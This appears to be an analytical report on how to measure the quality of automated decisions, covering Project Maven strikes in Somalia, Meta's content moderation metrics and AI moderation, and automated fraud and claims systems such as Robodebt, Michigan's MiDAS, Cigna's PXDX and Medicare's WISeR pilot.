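The most direct attempt to compare civilian harm with and without AI concerns Somalia, where the United States has for years attacked al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study for the news site The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compares the two years before Maven's software arrived at an American base in the country, in December 2017, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

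| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

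The second part is more relevant to decision quality but less certain. The shares in the last row correspond to about nine harmful strikes out of 64 and a little over 30 out of 153. A gap that size could easily arise by chance. Deaths per strike are even less reliable, because a single strike on a crowded place can alter the average.

The figures also depend on which reports Airwars accepts. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, but a 2025 Common Dreams article gave Airwars's minimum for the entire period since 2007 as 92. Airwars may have revised its records since then or used a broader category of reports for the study. The difference is large enough to matter for a finding that rests on 19 deaths.

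A more serious difficulty is that other things changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the government loosened the rule requiring commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have led to more strikes, more harm per strike, or both, without AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

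Strike totals from later years suggest that the rules explain the number of strikes in Somalia better than the software does. If Maven had been the main cause of the increase, strikes should have stayed frequent for as long as the military had it, but they rose and fell with the president's policy. According to Common Dreams, the United States carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency, while the military's use of Maven was growing elsewhere. DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports that the number reached a record 124 in 2025, after Trump returned to office and again lifted restrictions. These totals are not strictly comparable with those of Airwars, and how much the forces in Somalia used Maven in each year is not public.

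They don't show whether Maven affected the harm done by each strike. A fairer comparison would look at the months before and after Maven arrived, using only those after the rules changed. But there were few such months, and they probably had too few strikes to give a clear answer.

The study does count against the claim, made by supporters of AI targeting, that it protects civilians. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to protecting them. If the early version had made strikes in Somalia much safer, one might expect the share that harmed civilians to fall, but it rose. Looser rules could have hidden a modest improvement. The first models probably did not help much, though. Bot Mutiny cites figures from Manson's book that put their detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to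 Somalia, since developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

To do better studies, researchers would need to know which strikes involved AI. The US military has disclosed this in a few cases. In February 2024 an official at Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later accepted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But in March 2026 the military said that it had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. If it recorded whether each strike used AI, investigators could compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules.

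## What do content moderation numbers measure?

Social media companies publish far more about their decisions than armies do. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports how many posts it removes, what share of them it found before users complained, how many removals were mistakes, and how often people see content that breaks the rules. Most of these numbers can improve while the decisions stay the same or get worse.

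### From classifier to appeal

When someone publishes a post, a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) estimates how likely it is to break a rule. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) studies a system with the usual two thresholds. The software allows posts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a person. So unlike the benefits agency's software, a moderation system often acts without a reviewer when its estimate is very high or very low.

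Moderators don't have to work through the queue in order of arrival. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compares the queue to emergency room triage, where the most critical cases go first. If a moderator removes a post, its author can often appeal, and a second review then restores the post or confirms the removal.

The share of posts sent to human reviewers can change even when the meaning of the posts doesn't. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues set a moderation system's thresholds on ordinary English, then used software to rewrite about 3,000 English examples, some hateful and some harmless, in a mixture of Tamil and English. The rewriting changed the system's action on 26.5% of them. The share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. The system also became stricter with hateful posts, letting through 1.1% instead of 4.0%. The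 test used a single classifier and artificial text, but a platform that gains users in a new language could still need far more moderators with no increase in bad behaviour.

### Removals and the proactive rate

The number of removals depends on both how much bad content people post and how well the platform finds it, as Meta's example of 10 million copies of one spam link shows. The *proactive rate* is the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) announced that its proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%.

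Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that Facebook's own researchers estimated the company dealt with only 3 to 5% of the hate speech on its platform. The estimate comes from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public.

A high proactive rate and a low recall can both be accurate. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, 39 of them before anyone complains, its proactive rate is 97.5% (39 of 40) and its recall is 4% (40 of 1,000). The proactive rate excludes the 960 posts the company missed, a limitation Facebook acknowledged.

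The rate also depends on user reports and how Meta counts them. Meta's *Proactive rate* notes that the rate might fall if user reporting improves, so it could also rise if people report less. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, a report about a post used to count as a report about the comments under it. When Meta dropped that rule in 2023, the proactive rate rose for several types of violation, although the software was no better at finding them.

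### Time to removal

Fast moderation matters mostly because it limits how many people see a harmful post. Facebook pointed out in 2018 that hate speech that gets a million views in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech that gets 10 views in 30 minutes. But if success is measured by average time to removal, removing the first post after 10 minutes counts as a better result than removing the second after 30.

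Averages also depend on which cases they include. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), the social media app's report on moderation in Saudi Arabia, gives an average resolution time of 31 minutes for reports of discrimination and violence. This average excludes automated actions. Suppose half of the reports took human moderators 10 minutes and the other half took 52. If software took over the quick half, the published average would rise from 31 minutes to 52, even though no post stayed up longer than before.

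A legal deadline can push moderators toward removing posts. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful posts. It threatened fines for systematic failures, but not for removing lawful posts. A moderator who is still unsure as the deadline approaches has a reason to remove the post, just as a patent examiner who runs out of time has a reason to grant the patent.

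### Moderators' quotas and accuracy scores

A daily quota fixes the average time per post. For example, 400 posts in an eight-hour shift leave 72 seconds for each, the same as the hurried caseworker had. To discourage guessing, a manager might have an auditor score a sample of each moderator's decisions for accuracy. But if only 5% of the posts in a queue break the rules, a moderator who approves everything unread will score 95%. The score also measures agreement with the auditor, who can be wrong.

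Automation can worsen a moderator's numbers even if the moderator is as skilled as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using large language models to remove posts from the queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. This is a sensible way to save moderators' time, but the remaining posts are presumably harder, so handling times are likely to rise and accuracy scores to fall. A manager who kept the old quota would be demanding the same pace on harder cases.

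None of these scores measures how the work affects moderators. In legal action against Meta, former outsourced moderators in Kenya have described severe mental health problems. Some of them earned as little as $1.50 an hour for reviewing graphic content.

### Appeals and reversals

Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts in a month, 100,000 of them by mistake. If users appeal one in ten of the mistaken removals and win half of those appeals, the platform restores 5,000 posts. It has then reversed 0.5% of its removals, although 10% were wrong.

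Reversals can fall because the platform is making fewer mistakes, fewer people choose to appeal, the second reviewer is less careful, or the platform is short of staff. Meta had fewer reviewers from early 2020 because of the pandemic and could not always offer an appeal. Users could still register their disagreement, but Meta left these cases out of its appeal figures until it changed its method in 2022.

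### Prevalence

Facebook called prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, its most important metric. Staff estimate it by labeling a random sample of views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. Facebook (2019) lists four reasons why people see harmful content: the company detects it too late, takes too long to review it, reviews it wrongly or never detects it. Prevalence reflects all four, so it is a much better measure than the proactive rate.

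Prevalence is expensive to estimate. If the true share of violating views is 0.10%, a simple random sample would need about 384,000 labelled views to get within 0.01 percentage points. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company therefore samples more heavily where violations are more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper system in which software chooses the views to sample each day and a language model labels them.

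The table follows the invented platform for three months. In February, people post twice as much bad content, and the software catches all the extra content. In March, the platform lowers its threshold and removes another 500,000 posts, all of them harmless.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Violating posts removed before anyone sees them | 900,000 | 1,900,000 | 1,900,000 |
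| Harmless posts removed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| All removals | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Views of violating posts | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| All views | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Prevalence | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Precision of removals | 90% | 95% | 76% |

Removals rose by 150% over the three months, but prevalence did not change. The extra removals in February were worth making, because without them prevalence would have risen to about 1.1%, assuming those posts would have drawn as many views each as the ones the software missed. The extra removals in March did only harm. Prevalence doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts only views of violating posts and so leaves out lawful posts that the platform wrongly removes.

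A platform therefore needs a second sample, drawn from the posts it removed. Meta's *Precision* describes this check, in which staff relabel removed items and estimate how many broke the rules. Meta began publishing the results in December 2025.

Meta's prevalence measure also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, and it is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to views. Within a category, a mild insult and a cruel one therefore count the same if the same number of people see them.

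### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, they must describe their automated tools and give indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report accuracy separately for each EU language, which could reveal problems like those in the Tamil experiment.

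The Act doesn't define accuracy, and the figure a platform can report depends heavily on the definition it chooses. In January, 90% of the invented platform's removals were correct. If it counted only reversals on appeal as errors, it could report 99.5% accuracy. If users published a billion posts that month, it could also say that it treated 99.98% of them correctly, since it wrongly removed 100,000 and failed to remove another 100,000 that it should have.

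Researchers also question what counts as a correct decision. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, point out that telling legal from illegal content is difficult, and that countries define even child sexual abuse material differently. They consider it still unclear how to test whether partly automated moderation complies with the Act. Meta's precision figure measures whether removals followed Meta's own rules, so the removal of a lawful post can count as correct.

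Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators accredit to report illegal content. Platforms must prioritise their reports. The interviewees described a growing workload without extra resources, and the study found that the published data can misrepresent their work. Regulators can withdraw accreditation from a flagger whose reports are inaccurate, so these organisations at least have a reason not to put volume ahead of accuracy.

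Services are also hard to compare. In a report on Facebook for the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) notes that it could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services.

### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting those made against large spam attacks. The following month it announced that it would search proactively mainly for illegal content and serious violations, and rely more on user reports for the rest. It also switched off some inaccurate automated systems and raised the thresholds of others.

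Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Removing less content would explain part of that drop. A platform that wrongly removes 15% of what it takes down will halve its mistakes if it halves its removals, even if its decisions are no more accurate. But Meta's later figures suggest that its decisions did improve. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were wrong by the middle of 2026.

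Meta also reported that prevalence had stayed largely the same in most areas, which is good evidence that many of the abandoned removals had achieved little. The longest series available from Meta's reports is for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
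| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for reviewers, which affect how they label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share tripled in 18 months, although each report described prevalence as consistent in most areas. Some of the increase probably came from the change in labelling, but Meta's explanations don't show how much.

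Prevalence also depends on the rules. If Meta starts allowing a certain insult, views of it no longer count towards the figure. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, argues that Meta's figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what was happening on its platforms, because the January changes affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's steadier figures, since Meta's rules may allow comments that an outside group considers hateful.

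### The move to AI moderation

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026), Meta announced that it would hand more moderation to advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much content offering or seeking sex as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The most informative result was a 7% fall in views of ads with scams and other serious violations, because it measures what people saw.

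*Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the 90% as a share of staff instead of review requests, which is a much larger claim.

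On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published the concerns of several unnamed Meta employees. They said that the AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and often removes harmless content, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). One described "skeleton teams" after heavy cuts, and employees also said that mistakes had become harder to correct. In its March announcement, Meta had given appeals over disabled accounts as an example of decisions in which people would keep a key role. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who lost an account by mistake often had no way to appeal except to more AI.

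The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These counts, like a platform's own removal counts, are hard to interpret. The number may have risen because more people heard of the group and reported to it, and Meta said that most of the Brazilian cases followed court orders or electoral rules.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the newer AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement, which does not break down the results by language or type of content.

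Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose moderators make 90% of their mistakes on posts in English and 10% on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do in English and 50% more in other languages, it makes 13% fewer overall. Accuracy figures for each language would show whether something like this is happening.

There is some evidence that the AI helps. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the middle of 2026. But Meta had said in March that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so the new method may account for part of the fall. A more lasting problem arises if similar models moderate posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence. If both mistake a coded slur for a harmless joke, the post stays up and isn't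 counted. People still need to label some samples independently to find such errors.

### Fewer mistakes per decision, more decisions

As Naito's example of a regulator showed, a lower error rate doesn't reduce the total number of errors if volume grows too much. If *N* is the number of decisions and *e* the share that are wrong, a new system with *N′* and *e′* makes more mistakes in total when

$$\frac{N'}{N} > \frac{e}{e'}$$

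If mistakes per decision fall by 13%, the total number of mistakes still rises when the number of decisions grows by more than about 15% (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15). Such growth is plausible because, with AI, moderators' hours no longer limit the number of decisions.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* makes the same point about removals. If the company acts on more content at the same precision, more of its removals will be wrong. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its millions of daily removals in December 2024 were mistakes, which implies hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day.

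An AI can make more errors in total than human moderators and still be an improvement. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. On the same queue, an AI that matched Meta's claim would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrongful ones, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals. On a queue twice as long with the same mix of posts, it would make 1,980 correct removals and 174 wrongful ones. That is 1,080 more correct removals and 74 more wrongful ones than the moderators made. The result is an improvement unless a wrongful removal does about 15 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The trade-off would be worse if the platform had doubled the queue by lowering its threshold for review.

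The mistakes may also come in bursts. A moderator who misunderstands a rule affects the posts in one queue, but a fault in an automated system can affect every similar post until somebody notices. At the end of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

The work of correcting mistakes depends on how many there are rather than on the error rate. In the example, 174 people instead of 100 have reason to appeal. If the platform has also halved its appeals team, each remaining reviewer has about three and a half times as many wrongful removals to correct.

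## What happened when fraud systems were built to flag more people?

A mistaken fraud finding can cost someone their wages or tax refund, while a social media user who loses a post by mistake can usually write another. Mistakes in fraud detection are also better documented than those in most fields, because courts, inquiries and one of the agencies involved reviewed old decisions.

### Averaged income in Australia

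Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed it and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Budget measures usually come with an expected saving, so the government had reason to want many debts before anyone had shown that people owed them.

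The scheme compared the income people reported while on benefits with tax office figures. It spread a person's income evenly over the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially misleading for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

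Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The student's income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the whole year. The software therefore calculates A$500 of apparently undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the student is billed A$3,250 despite owing nothing.

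By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in her preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that the scheme used averaging "without other evidence" to decide people's entitlements. Nobody had to look at a payslip first, so the person accused was largely responsible for finding the mistake.

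Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

The scheme continued during those four years despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government kept sending notices even after rulings in individual people's favour. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government decided only in 2020 to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. It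 also settled a class action that year, and the prime minister apologised.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began handling claims in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in 2018 how MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter over every week of that quarter, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some weeks.

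When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the claimant received a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and if they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had committed fraud. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said the error was unintentional. In a 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system ran on "logic trees", or fixed rules, and could not determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

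Failing to answer an agency's questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud when the person no longer expects to hear from the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, received benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, when she was no longer claiming benefits. By her own account, she neglected to read it. A year later, the agency found that she had committed fraud because she had not replied. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount.

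The agency wanted to automate as much of the claims process as possible, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* Fraud findings also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The state's accounts therefore looked better when the software found more fraud, though this doesn't prove that officials wanted false accusations.

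A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. CSG proposed that an examiner review each of the software's recommendations, and that a manager approve any decision that went against the software. Even a conscientious examiner with a long queue would have had a reason to agree with the software, because they could then finish the case without having to persuade a manager.

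The agency eventually let the software issue many findings by itself, usually at night. Staff could also make the decision, but they applied the same logic trees as the software.

### The findings that nobody appealed

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period. The Small Business Association of Michigan gives the results.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
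|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the software flagged the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

News reports often give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an interim review in 2016 of only some of the cases.

Nobody had appealed any of the findings in the table. The agency reversed 43,928 uncontested decisions, so a count of successful appeals would have missed all of them. The court found that errors in the agency's notices left many people unaware of the finding until the deadline to appeal had passed.

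The people who did appeal usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. But they had to wait behind a backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

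Some people whose fraud findings were reversed may still have failed to report earnings. When the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement, it published its reasons for the reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, which the US Department of Labor no longer allowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. The 70% is therefore best read as the share of findings the agency could not support.

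The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that involved an investigator. Investigators may have helped, but the cases that reached them were probably different from those the software closed alone. Even with an investigator involved, the agency could not support 44% of its findings. A person who applies the same rule to the same averaged wages will mostly repeat the software's mistake.

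The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS began. According to a 2021 ruling by the District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director did so because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. A lawyer who had run the agency's policy unit testified that he had recommended against the logic trees but that his advice was not followed. The review of old cases continued into 2017, so someone who received an automatic fraud finding in late 2013 could have waited more than three years for a correction.

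More advanced software would not have solved the main problem in either Australia or Michigan, because no model can reliably infer from a year's or a quarter's total earnings which weeks somebody worked. The agencies needed to check payslips or call the employer, steps that automation had skipped.

Flagging fewer people is not always better, though. The same Michigan agency later made at least $3.9 billion in improper payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, most of which was unlikely to be recovered, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*.

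### Why banks cry wolf

Banks must report transactions to the government if they suspect money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as legitimate income. Officials use the reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank can be fined for failing to report a real case. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows how large fines can produce more reports but less information.

A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let *q* be the probability that a transaction is money laundering, *c* the cost of filing a report and *F* the fine for a case that the bank failed to report. If the authorities eventually discover every such case, and there is no penalty for a needless report, the bank saves money by reporting whenever

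$$qF > c, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{c}{F}$$

The fine therefore sets the bank's threshold. Suppose a report costs $100 to file and the bank has 11,100 unusual transactions. A hundred of them look very suspicious and each have a 40% chance of being money laundering. Another 1,000 each have a 4% chance, and the remaining 10,000 each have a 0.2% chance. Officials have time to investigate 100 reports.

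| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if *q* is above | Reports | Real cases among them | Precision | Real cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 80 | 7% | 7 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 11,100 | 100 | 0.9% | 1 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every real case, and the officials find almost none of them. The bank knows which hundred transactions are the most suspicious, but the officials can't tell because it reports all 11,100 in the same way.

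The last column assumes that officials pick reports at random. If each report included the bank's own estimate of *q*, or if officials could sort the reports using police records, they would lose much less. Charging for reports would also help. With a $10,000 fine, a $900 fee would raise the bank's cost per report to $1,000 and its threshold back to 10%.

Pressure on banks can also improve what they report. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This doesn't contradict Takáts, who is concerned with excessive fines. An inspector may find that a bank was barely looking for suspicious transactions, and the bank will find more real cases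 once it looks properly.

In the United States, nobody knows how many of these filings, called suspicious activity reports, are useful. Banks send them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, which passes them on to law enforcement. The Government Accountability Office found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. A bank therefore knows how many reports it files and what a missed one could cost, but has little idea whether anyone needed them.

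Better figures exist for currency transaction reports, which banks must file for large cash transactions whether or not they look suspicious. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of these in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, according to GAO. An investigator may still need an unopened report years later. Because a fixed rule triggers these reports, the low percentage is not evidence that fear of fines makes banks report too much.

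### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for tests they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a company doctor must review the claim first. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal documents on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled this step for certain cheap tests and procedures. Cigna's software, PXDX, checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the treatment acceptable. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a doctor for denial.

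Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took 10 seconds to do 50. Every month Cigna sent its doctors a spreadsheet showing how many of these cases each had handled. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company measured how many cases doctors cleared but apparently not whether they checked them.

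The savings depended on the pace. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, and it added the test. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, the usual reviews would have cost more than $3.5 million, which is more than Cigna expected to save by denying the claims.

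Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so a denial affects who pays and does not prevent care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse.

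Muney could be right about most of the denials. A doctor can't contribute any medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the denials were exactly as accurate as the list, and ProPublica's documents don't show how accurate the list was. Appeals wouldn't show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had found the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previous record of it. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

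### Paying contractors for each denial

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing AI-assisted review in six states on 1 January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR, covers services that officials consider prone to fraud or waste. Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste* lists skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery among them. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* explains that one technology company runs the reviews in each state and can receive a share of the savings from denied services.

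The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets out how it calculates companies' fees in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. When a company turns down a request for advance approval, its fee starts from the average Medicare spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the provider didn't ask in advance, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it and earns a fee for a denial, based on the payment Medicare avoided. The company earns no such fee for an approval.

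These rules push contractors much as fines for missed cases push banks. In a doubtful case, the contractor can gain by denying the request and gets nothing for approving it. But CMS has added several safeguards that Cigna's system apparently lacked. A licensed clinician must review every denial. A company loses its fee if the provider successfully appeals, and CMS audits decisions and can reduce payments or end the contract of a company that performs badly. Providers may also resubmit a request as often as they like. The company must pay for each new review but can earn only one fee per patient for a given service, so a careless denial becomes expensive if the provider persists.

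The safeguards are weaker when nobody persists. Let *P* be the fee for a denial, *a* the share of wrongful denials that providers or patients get overturned, and *s* the share of denials that CMS audits. If *Q* is the penalty for each wrongful denial that an audit finds, a wrongful denial is unprofitable, leaving aside the cost of reviews, only when

$$sQ > (1-a)P$$

If people overturned only 5% of wrongful denials and CMS audited 2% of all denials, the penalty would have to be at least 47.5 times the fee. Both percentages are invented, and doctors who want to be paid for an expensive implant will probably challenge far more than 5% of denials. CMS can also impose a high effective penalty without a large fine, because a low accuracy score reduces what the company earns on its other denials.

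A drop in Medicare spending alone would not show that the pilot works. Skin substitutes account for by far most of the spending on the services it covers, and that spending has grown mainly because of rising prices, which advance approval does not affect. CMS introduced new payment rates for skin substitutes nationwide on the day WISeR began, according to the summary of KFF's analysis in InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Spending could therefore fall sharply in the six states even if the contractors made no useful decisions.

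### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the investigations that followed found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and to be right about a larger share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by several news organisations, reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

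The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out age, gender and nationality. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. There, one employee would check whether it was worth investigating, a second would investigate, and someone in another department would make the final decision. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

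The city first ran the model on past applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. After developers reweighted the cases in the training data, this difference nearly disappeared. In internal tests the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

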